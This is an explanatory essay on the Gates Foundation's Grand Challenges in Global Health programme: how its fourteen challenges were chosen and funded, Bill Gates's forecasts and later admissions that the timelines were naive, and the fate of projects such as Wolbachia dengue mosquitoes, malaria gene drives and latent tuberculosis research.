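# The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health and the overoptimism of targeted science

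## What was the Grand Challenges programme and how did it work?

Grand Challenges in Global Health was a research programme that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation announced in January 2003 to remove scientific obstacles to better health in poor countries. A board of scientists chose fourteen obstacles, and the foundation and its partners paid research teams, most of them at universities, to look for ways to overcome them. The first grants came in 2005. The programme eventually supported 44 projects involving scientists in 33 countries, with more than $450 million in funding. The foundation later reused the Grand Challenges name for other schemes with different rules.

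### Targeted science

The programme was an example of targeted science, meaning research that a funder pays for to reach a goal the funder has named. Targeted science is usually contrasted with investigator-initiated research, in which scientists choose their own questions and submit unsolicited applications. *Targeted Research* (2020), an entry in the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, defines the term as research for which an institute sets aside money in a specific scientific area and then solicits applications.

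Targeted science differs from curiosity-driven science in who chooses the question. Targeted work can still be basic research, and several of the programme's largest grants went to basic immunology. But a funder who names a goal has committed to a result ahead of time. Scientists who follow their own curiosity can switch questions when the experiments go badly. A team funded by a foundation to make a measles vaccine that needs no refrigeration has less freedom to switch, and anyone can check later whether the vaccine exists.

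*Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016), a retrospective for the foundation, says the programme differed from other grant schemes because it began with a list of big goals rather than particular projects or scientists. The foundation's board chose each obstacle, and applicants proposed ways past it.

### Davos, Hilbert and the partners

Bill Gates announced the programme on 26 January 2003 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. In *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health* (2003), the Gates Foundation argued that the programme was needed because only 10 percent of medical research went to the diseases that caused 90 percent of the world's health burden. The founders assumed that with more money and encouragement, existing science could remove some of the obstacles.

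Gates modelled the programme on the list of 23 unsolved problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert set his colleagues in 1900. Mantell (2003) reported that Gates hoped a similar list would redouble efforts in global health. A proof is enough to solve a mathematical problem, but a vaccine that works in a mouse still has to go through translation, which is the trials, approval, manufacture, purchase and delivery needed to turn a laboratory result into a product in use.

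The first $200 million went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that the US Congress established to raise private money in support of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The non-profit administered the programme and the NIH supplied scientific advice. According to the National Library of Medicine, Richard Klausner, who directed the Gates Foundation's global health work, asked Harold Varmus to chair the scientific board. Varmus was a Nobel laureate, a former director of the NIH and president of the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The board's 20 members came from 13 countries and included Anthony Fauci of the NIH, Mexico's health minister Julio Frenk, and a scientist from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

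### What counted as a grand challenge

The board's leaders explained their reasoning in *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003), published in *Science* on 17 October 2003. They repeated the definition from their earlier call for ideas, in which a grand challenge was a request for one particular advance in science or technology that would "remove a critical barrier" keeping poorer countries from overcoming a major health problem. The advance also had to be feasible and likely to have a global impact. They admitted that the board had struggled over the definition throughout.

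In the programme's model, a "critical path" leads from present knowledge to the solution of a health problem. A roadblock is a place where something blocks that path, and a grand challenge is the breakthrough that would get past it. Applicants had to be able to describe the path in advance. HIV, malnutrition and poor access to medical care therefore did not qualify, and Varmus and colleagues called them "big problems". In an interview for Walgate's *Gates Foundation picks 14 grand challenges for global disease research*, Klausner said that even finding an AIDS vaccine was not a grand challenge, but solving the bottleneck that prevented one was.

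The board wrote up every challenge in the same format, and the second on the list is a good example. According to the Gates Foundation's *Prepare Vaccines that Do Not Require Refrigeration*, the background was that advances in materials science had made it possible to stabilise vaccines against heat and freezing. The roadblock was the cold chain, the unbroken series of refrigerators and cold boxes that childhood vaccines need on their way to a clinic, which is difficult and very expensive to maintain. The challenge was to develop general methods that would keep any vaccine stable without the cold chain. The expected benefits were more effective immunisation and cheaper delivery. A heat-stable measles vaccine alone would have been useful but would not have met the challenge as written. In practice, the three teams that won grants under this heading all started with a few particular vaccines,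 including measles in two cases.

The Gates Foundation's *Fourteen Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced in $200 Million Initiative* grouped the challenges under seven goals. The table lists them in shortened form. Its last two columns total the first 43 grants, using the project descriptions that Grand Challenges in Global Health issued in June 2005.

| Goal | Challenge | Grants | $ million |
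|---|---|---|---|
| Improve childhood vaccines | 1. Single-dose vaccines that work soon after birth | 2 | 20.4 |
| | 2. Vaccines that need no refrigeration | 3 | 14.6 |
| | 3. Needle-free delivery of vaccines | 5 | 38.0 |
| Create new vaccines | 4. Reliable tests in model systems for live attenuated (weakened) vaccines | 3 | 27.9 |
| | 5. How to design antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system recognises, for protective immunity | 4 | 57.2 |
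| | 6. Which immune responses protect people | 6 | 81.6 |
| Control insects that transmit disease | 7. A genetic strategy to deplete or incapacitate an insect population | 4 | 37.7 |
| | 8. A chemical strategy to do the same | 3 | 16.2 |
| Improve nutrition | 9. A full range of nutrients in a single staple plant | 4 | 36.8 |
| Improve drug treatment of infectious diseases | 10. Drugs and delivery systems that minimise drug resistance | 2 | 10.7 |
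| Cure latent and chronic infections | 11. Therapies that cure latent infections | 1 | 20.0 |
| | 12. Immunological methods that cure chronic infections | 4 | 41.2 |
| Measure health accurately and cheaply in poor countries | 13. Technologies to assess the health of populations | 1 | 18.8 |
| | 14. Technologies to test one patient for many conditions at the point of care | 1 | 15.4 |

The first six challenges, which concerned vaccines, received 23 of the 43 grants and about 55 percent of the money. The largest sum went to challenge 6, which was to find out what vaccine designers should aim for. Even if a team had fully met it, the vaccines would still have had to be designed.

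Varmus and colleagues acknowledged that the list leaned heavily towards infectious disease and gave two reasons. Infections account for the widest gaps in health between rich and poor countries, and their causes are well known, which makes the technical obstacles easier to formulate. More generally, they acknowledged that a board that asks for a describable path will favour problems that scientists already understand fairly well.

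### From 1,048 ideas to 43 offers

The programme selected challenges first and then projects. On 1 May 2003 the board asked scientists around the world to suggest obstacles. Dickson reported that the organisers wanted 10 to 15 of them and offered examples, such as making mosquitoes inhospitable to disease organisms or stabilising antigens against heat. Both examples appeared in some form on the final list, as did latent tuberculosis and micronutrients, which the foundation had mentioned in January. Some ideas on the list therefore predated the public's suggestions. By 20 July the board had received 1,048 submissions from 75 countries.

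The board's executive committee merged closely related ideas, and the full board met on 17 and 18 August at the Airlie conference centre. Two or more members presented each candidate, and the board discussed it and decided by consensus. The questions that Varmus and colleagues recorded from the discussion were sensible, but none concerned how long a solution might take. They covered whether the roadblock was difficult and discrete, whether good proposals would come in, whether enough work was already under way to make the challenge redundant, how many diseases a solution would affect, and whether it would suit poorer places.

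According to *GCGH* (Jordan 2003), a summary that an official of the Foundation for the NIH sent to the members, Klausner told the meeting that it had been very hard to come up with novel ideas or to formulate the roadblocks. Yiming Shao, of China's disease control centre, hoped the programme would take more risks than the NIH usually did. Julie Gerberding, who headed the US Centers for Disease Control, wondered how anyone would measure its success, and Yongyuth Yuthavong, a Thai scientist, advised building in evaluation from the start. The board dropped some topics because they seemed unlikely to have much impact and others because nobody could yet turn them into a grand challenge.

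The second phase began when the list was published in October. More than 1,500 research teams sent letters of intent, again from 75 countries. After a first screening, about 405 of them wrote full proposals. According to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*, more than 150 technical experts on seven panels then judged how likely each proposal was to solve its challenge, based on the technical approach and the team's qualifications and management. The executive committee and staff from the two foundations used the panels' comments to choose which teams would go on to negotiations.

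On 27 June 2005 the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005) announced offers worth $436.6 million. About one in 35 letters of intent and one in nine full proposals had led to an offer. The board had expected to make awards around October 2004, so the programme was about eight months behind schedule before its research began.

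### The money and the count of projects

Grants lasted up to five years and could reach $20 million. Only one project, a search at Imperial College London for drugs against latent tuberculosis, received the maximum. The smallest grant, $662,000, went to a Spanish team working on a nasal hepatitis B vaccine, and the median was $8.8 million. Some projects had to meet interim milestones to receive the full amount. At Airlie, the board had insisted on keeping the power to freeze funds if things went badly. It also wanted every applicant to present a plan for intellectual property and sharing before receiving any money. The winning teams prepared "global access plans" meant to keep their products affordable and usable in poor countries.

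The Gates Foundation first committed $200 million. Walgate reported a rise to $250 million in autumn 2003, but the foundation's own history records only one increase, of $250 million in May 2005, which brought the commitment to $450 million. Gates explained that the foundation wanted to support more of the good proposals it had received. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, then contributed $27.1 million and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research $4.5 million, bringing the total to $481.6 million. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Announced* (2003) gives this total as the commitment at launch, although more than half of it was added more than two years later.

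Sources count 43, 44 or 45 projects, mostly because they date from different times. The foundation offered 43 grants in June 2005 and said it was still reviewing other proposals. One more research grant followed. The latest of the 44 entries in the Gates Foundation's *All Awards*, dated August 2006, is for a project on rapid diagnostic tests led by David Kelso at Northwestern University, and no such project was among the original 43. The Gates Foundation's *Northwestern University* (2006) puts that grant at $4.9 million over 51 months.

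The higher count of 45 grants, worth $458 million, comes from the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Grants Awarded* (2005). The extra one is probably a grant for ethics, so 44 is the number to use for the research itself. The World Health Summit describes 44 research grants plus a supporting project on ethical, social and cultural issues. Singer, Taylor and colleagues, who ran that project, date their award to November 2005 in *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2007).

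### What the design ruled out

Varmus and colleagues wrote that the insistence on a critical path ruled out "the broad field-building and exploratory research that usually underlies breakthroughs". This is a striking concession from the leaders of a programme seeking breakthroughs. The choice is defensible, since other funders, above all the NIH, already paid for exploratory work, which gave a new programme some reason to specialise. But it left the programme dependent on the exploratory work others had already done. Judging by Challenge 6, too little had been done on vaccines, because scientists did not yet know which immune responses a vaccine against malaria, tuberculosis or HIV should produce.

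Capacity building was also outside the programme's remit. Varmus and colleagues gave as examples more biomedical laboratories in the developing world and more training in global health. Many projects did involve researchers from poor countries, but the board decided at Airlie that such collaboration was desirable, not mandatory. The board put off clean water and non-communicable disease for later workshops because it had found no convincing challenge in either.

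The programme classed problems of access and delivery as big problems rather than grand challenges, so research on health systems was not on its list. Its stated goal was nonetheless "deliverable technologies", tools that would be cheap to make, easy to distribute and simple to use, and teams had to plan for delivery. Some public health specialists objected at the time, and Dickson (2003) warned in an editorial of the "long and slippery path" from laboratory to pharmacy. Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist on the board, told Walgate that the foundation's separate programmes on malaria, tuberculosis and other diseases dealt with implementation. Under that division of labour, a Grand Challenges team could meet all the requirements of its grant and still depend on others to get the result to patients.

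AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. A directed AI safety programme is one with a named technical goal, a budget and an end date. Its funders have to estimate, as the Gates Foundation did, how long it will take to overcome an obstacle that nobody has yet overcome.

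## What did the founders predict, and what did they later admit?

In 2003 and 2005 the programme's founders spoke at length about what the research could achieve but rarely said when. Their main public statements named a date only once, in a forecast about global health science in general. The most specific prediction about the programme itself, that several heat-stable vaccines would exist by 2010, comes from Bill Gates's recollection at the end of that year. The table lists the predictions in order and marks those that come from later recollection or reporting, since hindsight may have made them more specific.

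| When | Who | What they expected | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Gates | Research on AIDS, malaria and other diseases could save millions of lives | No date |
| October 2003 | Harold Varmus, chair of the scientific board | Hoped to solve several of the fourteen challenges | During the programme; no date |
| At the start, as Gates recalled in 2010 | Gates | "A bunch of" heat-stable vaccines | 2010 |
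| At the start, as Gates recalled in 2010 | Gates | Some projects saving lives | About 2010 |
| Probably about 2005, as the press reported in 2009 | Gates | About 80 percent of the projects would be dead ends | No date |
| May 2005 | Gates | More groundbreaking advances in health for poor countries than in the previous fifty years | 2015 |
| June 2005 | Elias Zerhouni, director of the NIH | Many of the projects would succeed | No date |
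| December 2010 | Gates | Probably not even one heat-stable vaccine | 2015 |
| December 2010 | Gates | Some projects saving lives | About 2020 |
| October 2014 | Gates | Would be "delighted" if 20 percent of the initial projects were in use and saving lives | October 2019 |

### Hopes at the launch

Gates's statement at Davos in January 2003 was conditional. He said in the Gates Foundation's announcement that "millions of lives could be saved" if research could overcome the scientific obstacles in AIDS, malaria and other diseases. Varmus went a little further that October. He called the fourteen challenges significant and difficult, and told the Gates Foundation that "we hope to solve several in the course of this new initiative". The board had defined solving a challenge as making the scientific advance, so Varmus's hope could have come true without any patient benefiting. The closest thing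 to a deadline was the five-year limit on each grant.

Gates made the only dated forecast in May 2005, in a speech to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the world's health ministers. He was "convinced" that the next ten years would bring more groundbreaking advances in health for the developing world than the last fifty had (Gates, 2005, *2005 World Health Assembly*). The forecast is little use for judging the programme, because he was talking about all research and there is no agreed way to count groundbreaking advances, but it does convey the optimistic mood. In the same speech, he asked why scientists could not replace nine months of tuberculosis drugs with a treatment that worked in three days.

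The speech also shows that Gates knew delivery was a problem. He told the ministers that getting a product to the people who need it "should never be an afterthought", and said that more than 30 million children a year were not getting basic vaccines that already existed. When he later admitted to underestimating this part of the work, he meant that he had misjudged its size, not that he had overlooked it.

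When the Gates Foundation announced grants for 43 projects in June 2005, Zerhouni, who ran the NIH and sat on the scientific board, was more optimistic in the foundation's press release than in his remarks to reporters. "Many of these research projects will succeed," he said in the release. In the remarks to reporters, which the NIH published as *Grand Challenges in Global Health Media Briefing*, he warned that some of the projects might not succeed, and added that the impact would be enormous "if only a few did".

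The programme had no public schedule for saving lives, but it did hold individual teams to detailed research schedules. *Chutzpah Science* (Corcoran 2005) reported that winners would have to invent technology on a deadline and would lose their money if they missed a milestone. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who won a grant for work on HIV, said that in no other grant "do you so precisely lay out what you expect to happen" (*Bill Gates 2.0*, a 2008 commentary on the Seattle news site Crosscut).

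### "We were naïve when we began"

That same commentary, from June 2008, already complained that the breakthroughs Gates had expected were "stubbornly failing to appear". Its writer interpreted Grand Challenges Explorations, the foundation's new scheme of first grants of about $100,000, as Gates's hedge against his own programme. Three years is a short time to judge vaccine research, so the disappointment probably had as much to do with the expectations set at the launch as with the science.

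Gates did not share it in public at first. In October 2010 the foundation brought its grant holders to Seattle to review five years of work. In *Discovery Science*, a post for the occasion, Gates (2010) praised the partnerships that several teams had formed with companies. He also singled out a method from James Baker's team at the University of Michigan for giving vaccines as nasal drops that did not need constant refrigeration. He conceded that some projects had failed scientifically, but did not say that any were late.

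Gates was much franker with *The New York Times*. NextBillion's *Five Years In, Gauging Impact of Gates Grants* (2010) carried the opening of the newspaper's article on 21 December, and the Deccan Herald ran a longer version. "We were naïve when we began," Gates said several times. He had once thought there would be "a bunch of thermostable vaccines by 2010", but the foundation was not even close, and he would be surprised to see even one by 2015. He gave the programme an A for drawing attention to ways science might save lives. He had thought some projects "would be saving lives by now", but he now expected that to be "more like in 10 years from now".

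The post and the interview conflict less than they appear to. Baker and others had techniques that worked in the laboratory, but nobody had a heat-stable vaccine that a clinic could order. Gates explained that he had underestimated how long it takes to get a product from the laboratory through clinical trials and low-cost manufacturing to acceptance in poor countries. The original expectation had left almost no time for those steps. Grants ran for up to five years from 2005, so teams could have had vaccines in use by 2010 only by finishing their research early or by running the trials, approval and manufacturing alongside it.

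Several scientists at the conference had another explanation, that Gates came from the software industry, where computing power constantly doubles, while biology moves far more slowly. Gates's 2005 speech partly supports this. He drew his lesson about delivery from the falling size and cost of computers, though he granted that information technology was very different from global health. But his background can't fully explain the omission, because Varmus and many of his colleagues on the board had spent their careers in biomedical research, and their recorded questions had left out time as well.

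### The tenth anniversary

Gates made the fullest admission in October 2014, at the programme's tenth-anniversary meeting in Seattle. "I was pretty naive about how long that process would take," he told an audience of nearly 1,000. Doughton (2014), in a *Seattle Times* article that HeraldNet reprinted as *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*, counted four uses of "naive". Gates now gave more reasons than he had before. He said that he had underestimated some of the scientific hurdles, and that he and his team had not thought hard enough about introducing new technology in countries where millions of people lack clean water and medical care.

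Gates (2014) made much the same admission in writing in *How can philanthropy transform medicine?*, where he said "we're not as far along as I hoped a decade ago". He blamed the process of taking an idea from proof of concept, the first convincing evidence that it works, through trials, approval and manufacture to distribution, which was "even slower and harder than I thought". His example was a machine that would test for several diseases in a small clinic. Several partnerships had built working prototypes, but the foundation still did not know whether the machine could be cheap enough, or how much a quick diagnosis would help a patient who could not get treatment straight away.

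He then made the prediction about 20 percent of the initial projects. *Bill Gates' Grand Challenge* (2014), a blog's copy of the article, includes a further sentence in which Gates expected much of the other 80 percent to advance science anyway, by "eliminating dead ends" or enabling other ideas. By that standard, hardly any project could count as a waste. The Gates Foundation's official statement that week (2014) was milder than the speech or the article. It quoted Gates as "delighted" with the first decade but "not satisfied".

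Varmus was less enthusiastic. "Was the program actually a success?" HeraldNet quotes him as asking. "We don't know." He urged the foundation to evaluate the programme critically.

Press reports of the anniversary compared the thin results with spending of $1 billion, about twice what the original projects received. The figure in The Economist's *A new challenge* (2014) includes Explorations, and Doughton's covers everything under the Grand Challenges banner. She put the original grants at nearly half a billion dollars. In *Grand Challenge Grants and the Gates Model* (2014), Steven Buchsbaum, a deputy director at the foundation, put the commitment to Explorations at $100 million, for more than 800 grants. Subtracting that and the original $450 million from the total leaves more than $400 million, which presumably went to follow-on grants and other schemes that shared the name. Doughton's verdict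 that no project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives also covers the later schemes.

### Errors of rate and errors of time

Gates has more or less claimed that he was right about what share of the projects would succeed but badly wrong about how long success would take. In 2014, the foundation estimated that 20 percent of the original projects were on track to have an effect in the real world, and he said this was in line with what he had expected at the start.

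The evidence mostly supports him. The foundation's announcements of 2003 and 2005 give no success rate, but Crosscut's *In cancer research, high risk is the new black* (2009) reported that Gates had predicted that "80 percent of these are likely to be dead ends". The article appeared five years before the anniversary, so he did not invent the figure to fit the results. It does not date the prediction, but it places the launch of Explorations "two years later in 2007", which suggests that Gates made the prediction at about the time of the first grants. Others sounded more hopeful. Zerhouni had spoken of "many" successes, and *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, the 2003 *Science* article by Varmus and colleagues, had recognised the advantages of solutions that were highly likely to succeed.

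The 20 percent figure meant different things at different times. In the earlier prediction, it was the share of projects that would not be dead ends. In 2014, it was the share that had reached a path towards development, which *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (Buchsbaum 2014) put at nine of the 44. Gates's new target was for 20 percent to be in use and saving lives by 2019. That is also about nine projects, so every project then on the path would have had to get through trials, approval and manufacture within five years, unless some of the others caught up. Gates said only that he would be delighted by this, so it is fairer to read the target as a good outcome than as his best guess.

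The error about timing is much clearer. By his own account, Gates at first expected the project to save its first lives within about five years. In 2010, after five years of work, he expected that to take another ten, which tripled his estimate of the total time. The 2014 target of 2019 roughly agrees with the 2010 estimate, although it covers a fifth of the projects and he had earlier spoken only of "some". He seems to have made the whole correction in 2010 and then kept to it.

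The two errors are hard to tell apart while a programme is still running. In 2014 none of the original projects was making a significant contribution to saving lives, which could mean that they had failed or that they were slow. A predicted success rate without a date is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Gates's 2014 statement was loose, but it was easier to refute than anything said at the launch because it specified a share, a standard and a year. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) focused instead on his tolerance of failure, and called his approach a marked departure from the way many foundations make grants.

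### How the foundation told the story later

The admissions became more general with time. The foreword to the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Retrospective (2005-2015)* (2016) says "People tend to underestimate how long new discoveries will take", whereas Gates had said "we" in 2010. It also claims that people underestimate how revolutionary discoveries will be, and that investment in innovation as a whole is "guaranteed to be paid back many times over", but it gives no evidence for the guarantee. It mentions none of the dates that the programme had missed, and describes the programme as ten years into a "generations-long process", though nobody had spoken of generations when the grants were limited to five years.

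The retrospective covers 14 of the 44 projects, and the foreword does not explain how the foundation chose them. Not all are success stories. The original approach of Baltimore's HIV project, for example, proved too difficult. But the foreword does not mention that Gates had once expected heat-stable vaccines by 2010, even though the collection includes Baker's nasal vaccines and another team's dry measles vaccine. In an undated post, *How Do We Measure The Impact of Grand Challenges*, Buchsbaum was more direct about the time involved, writing that turning a big idea into a product that reaches everyone who needs it "can take literally decades".

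When Gates spoke at the Grand Challenges meeting in Dakar, Senegal, in October 2023, he no longer mentioned the missed dates. "We always expected that most Grand Challenges projects would fail," he said (Gates, 2023, *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*), adding that if they had all succeeded, the foundation would not have been taking enough risks. This matches the old prediction of 80 percent dead ends, but it covers only the failure rate. The deadline he had set in 2014 had passed four years earlier, and he did not report how many of the original projects had met it.

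He did acknowledge that work on spreading altered genes through mosquito populations "went slowly" until a better gene-editing tool arrived, and said that if the foundation were choosing its nutrition challenge again, it would probably pick gut microbes over more nutritious crops. He also complained that people wait years for drugs for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria to be developed and approved. He argued from this that regulators should use their emergency powers, and did not connect the delays with his own early forecasts. His main example of a success was a project on latent tuberculosis, which had laid the groundwork for a large partnership to develop drugs. He said he was optimistic that the world would "soon" have the new tuberculosis drugs it needed, but did not give a year.

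## What became of the 44 projects?

Bill Gates gave the first rough count in December 2010, when the five-year grants were running out. According to the Deccan Herald, he estimated that the foundation had not renewed, or might soon not renew, up to two-thirds of them, or about 29 of the 44. This is a poor measure of failure because the foundation stopped funding projects for very different reasons. Some were not succeeding, either scientifically or because of political obstacles. In other cases, another group had found a better approach or the foundation had changed its goal. One grant, for research on exhausted immune cells, was ending because the work had attracted so much commercial money.

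The foundation also renewed projects that had not yet reached their goals. Leslie Vosshall of Rockefeller University and Richard Axel of Columbia University were looking for molecules that stop mosquitoes from detecting people. They got two more years, with two million compounds from the chemical company Bayer still to screen. The foundation raised its grant for a more nutritious cassava from $7 million to $12 million, although the team expected to need another ten years.

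### How the foundation graded the projects

The only published grading of the whole portfolio is Buchsbaum's, from 2014. Nine of the 44 projects (20 percent) were graded green, meaning they were on a path towards development. Ten (23 percent) were yellow because they had contributed essential tools or knowledge to other development projects. The remaining 25 (57 percent) were red because they had done neither, though Buchsbaum added that many had made solid scientific progress.

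A project turned green when its proof of concept was strong enough for the foundation to move it into development. This meant spending much more on it, with other funders where possible. Buchsbaum considered this a reasonably independent test, because the foundation tried to pick the best candidates for development wherever they came from. He hoped the number of green projects could stand in for lives saved, which would take far longer to show up.

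The test was less independent than it sounds, because the foundation chose and funded the projects, decided which ones to develop, and then counted its own decisions as results. A green label therefore meant the foundation believed a project deserved more money. Buchsbaum also gave no rule for deciding when a contribution was "essential", and he named only a handful of projects, so outsiders could not check most of the labels. Varmus had good reason to ask for a critical evaluation that autumn.

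The red group was also very mixed. It included a company that had run out of money, several needle-free and heat-stable vaccines whose failure Buchsbaum blamed on the wording of the challenge, and a project by the Nobel laureate Ralph Steinman that had produced a lot of knowledge but no specific product. Research that mainly helped patients in rich countries would presumably have counted as red too, since the foundation was tracking products for global health. Still, a funder has little reason to exaggerate its failures, so Buchsbaum's count of 25 red projects, more than half of the portfolio, is probably more trustworthy than the count of nine.

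Seven of the projects can be traced well past 2010. Six of them appear in the foundation's retrospective, so the seven probably did better than average.

### Wolbachia mosquitoes against dengue

Buchsbaum's example of a green project was Eliminate Dengue, led by Scott O'Neill, a biologist then at the University of Queensland in Australia. It is the programme's clearest success, although it succeeded with a different method from the one originally planned.

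Dengue is a viral disease spread by the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. The virus needs time to develop inside a mosquito before it can be passed on, so a mosquito that dies young doesn't spread the disease. O'Neill wanted to shorten the mosquitoes' lives with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in many insects but does not naturally infect *Aedes aegypti*. Researchers had found a strain that killed fruit flies early. Once introduced into a mosquito population, the bacterium should spread on its own. Infected females pass it to their offspring, and they have an advantage over uninfected females, which have no offspring when they mate with infected males.

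The Gates Foundation's *Modifying Mosquito Population Age Structure to Eliminate Dengue Transmission* (2016) describes O'Neill's work after he won about $6 million. The hard part was getting the bacterium into the mosquito. Connor McMeniman, a graduate student, injected 10,000 embryos over two years. By 2008, about three years after the grants began, the original idea had worked in the laboratory. The resulting strain persisted from one generation to the next and cut the mosquitoes' lifespan from 61 days to 27.

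Late that year the team also found that the bacterium stopped the dengue virus from multiplying inside the mosquito, which O'Neill called "totally unexpected". This turned out to be the useful discovery. For the first field trials, in two towns near Cairns in northern Australia in 2011, the team released mosquitoes with a strain called wMel, which blocks the virus but does not shorten the mosquito's life. Within weeks 20 percent of the mosquito eggs the team collected carried the bacterium. By April 90 percent did, and by September 98 percent of the local dengue mosquitoes had it. The life-shortening strain at the centre of the original proposal failed in the field. When the team tried it in two other places a year later, it spread quickly and then declined sharply. Trials in Vietnam gave the same result, and O'Neill's team settled on wMel.

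These trials showed that the bacterium could take over a wild mosquito population, but not that fewer people would catch dengue. It took another decade to find that out. A randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, published in 2021, found 77 percent fewer cases of symptomatic dengue where the team had released *Wolbachia* mosquitoes. Such a count can easily miss people with mild or no symptoms, so researchers in a second trial, in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, tested children's blood whether or not the children felt ill.

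The trial followed almost 6,000 schoolchildren from 2020 to 2024, and Davis reported the outcome in *Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (November 2026). About 4 percent of tests were positive for mosquito-borne infections in the areas with *Wolbachia* mosquitoes, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. The researchers calculated that the method was 68.5 percent effective against dengue and 73.3 percent against chikungunya, another virus that the same mosquitoes carry. According to ABC News' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026), all the neighbourhoods got the same pesticides and other controls, and there were too few Zika cases to measure any effect on it.

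This is strong evidence about infections, because the researchers assigned the neighbourhoods at random and the trial period included the largest dengue outbreak in the city's history. The trial was not designed to count deaths. Albert Ko of Yale University, one of the trial's leaders, told Davis that the mosquitoes would not be "a magic bullet", because transmission continues and outbreaks remain possible. His colleague Maurício Nogueira expects the virus to develop resistance at some point. The World Health Organization (WHO) had not yet vetted the method for international buyers, a step called prequalification.

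Trial releases have reached more than five million people in 11 countries, according to Research Professional News' *How a catalytic Gates Foundation grant sparked a global programme* (undated). That is a lot for a research project, but the disease infects as many as 300 million people a year. Ko mentioned that Singapore plans to spend $500 million on *Wolbachia* mosquitoes, but that money should not count towards O'Neill's method. CNA's *Releasing mosquitoes to fight dengue* (2026) describes a Singaporean project, begun in 2016, that releases only males to shrink the mosquito population through failed matings, so it does not need the virus-blocking effect.

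### Gene drives against malaria mosquitoes

Dengue kills far fewer people than malaria. According to the foundation's retrospective, about 500,000 people a year were hospitalised with severe dengue, and 2.5 percent of them, or roughly 12,500, died. Malaria killed an estimated 584,000 people in 2013. The programme's other genetic project on mosquitoes, which targets malaria, could therefore prevent many more deaths, but it has moved much more slowly.

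Austin Burt, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, proposed to spread a harmful gene through the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. Normally a gene on one chromosome of a pair has an even chance of reaching each offspring, so a harmful one soon dies out. A gene drive avoids this by copying itself. Burt planned to use homing endonuclease genes, which occur in yeast and other simple organisms. Such a gene makes an enzyme that cuts a particular DNA sequence on the opposite chromosome, and the cell may repair the cut by copying the gene into it. Nearly every offspring can then inherit the gene. If it disrupts female fertility, or destroys the X chromosomes in sperm so that most offspring are male, the population should shrink.

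Burt calculated that a small release could take over a local population in 20 generations, or about two years. The Gates Foundation's *Homing Endonuclease Genes* (2016) reports a similarly optimistic estimate from the same period by David Baker, a protein engineer at the University of Washington, who told a journalist that his laboratory could design enzymes for new targets within six months of starting. Burt recruited Baker and won $8.9 million for five years.

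The consortium had expected fruit flies to give an easy answer, but they turned out to be a poor choice. Work in mosquitoes went better. In 2008 Andrea Crisanti's laboratory at Imperial produced males with mostly Y-bearing sperm, but their offspring did not survive. In 2011 the researchers showed that the copying could work. They put a homing gene that targeted a green fluorescence gene into caged mosquitoes, and after 12 generations more than half of the offspring no longer had a working fluorescence gene. In 2014 the laboratory reported fertile males that fathered mostly sons. When it added three of these males for every wild one, the population died out in four of five cages within six generations.

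The 2014 result was impressive, but the mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, so using them in the wild would have required repeated releases. The 2011 experiment used a drive, but only against a harmless marker. Six to nine years after the grant, the team had demonstrated each part of Burt's proposal but had not combined them in one mosquito.

CRISPR, a gene-editing method that became available around 2013, removed much of the difficulty. Researchers can aim it at a new DNA sequence by changing a short guide molecule, whereas they have to re-engineer a homing enzyme for each target. Gates said in 2023 that researchers had since tested gene drives successfully on caged mosquito populations in Britain and Italy. The programme did not pay for the invention of CRISPR. Burt's consortium, by then called Target Malaria, was well placed to use it after years of work on the mathematics, the insects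 and the choice of genes, though CRISPR made much of the consortium's protein engineering unnecessary.

Field tests have been harder to achieve, and more than twenty years after the grant, Burt's two-year period has still not begun. The foundation added $4 million in 2010 and $19 million in 2012, and Target Malaria set up sites in Mali, Burkina Faso and Uganda. In October 2023 Gates said that nobody had yet tried a gene drive in the field. Tests would need regulatory approval and local support, and because mosquitoes cross borders, a release in one country affects its neighbours. Burkina Faso had allowed the project to release genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, but its government stopped the project's work there in August 2025.

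### Latent tuberculosis and exhausted T cells

Buchsbaum's example of a yellow project was the $20 million search for drugs against latent tuberculosis. People with a latent infection carry the bacterium without symptoms, and about 10 percent of them eventually fall ill. Treatment took nine months, too long for many to finish. Douglas Young of Imperial College London and about 100 colleagues aimed to identify the carriers most likely to become sick and to find drugs that would clear the infection faster.

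They found no such drug. According to the Gates Foundation (2016), the team first assumed that latent bacteria share one dormant state, and looked for genes that the bacteria needed to survive in it. After about a year, Young said, this "didn't get us anywhere". The drug company Novartis, a partner in the project, then screened its chemical library and found compounds that blocked the bacterium's survival proteins in laboratory tests, but none of them killed latent bacteria.

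The project changed after Clifton Barry of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent Young a Christmas card in December 2006 with scans of the lungs of a tuberculosis patient in South Korea. Young had expected the patches of infection to look equally active, but they varied enormously. Later scans showed some patches dying down during treatment while others in the same patient flared up. JoAnne Flynn of the University of Pittsburgh saw similar variation in infected monkeys. The researchers concluded that latent and active tuberculosis are parts of one spectrum, so a drug aimed at a single latent state would not work.

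Other researchers have accepted this picture. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of HIV and tuberculosis, describes infection and disease as a continuum and cites the same kind of scanning as evidence. The result was an awkward success for the programme, because the challenge was to find a therapy that would cure latent infection, and the team discovered that this misdescribed the problem.

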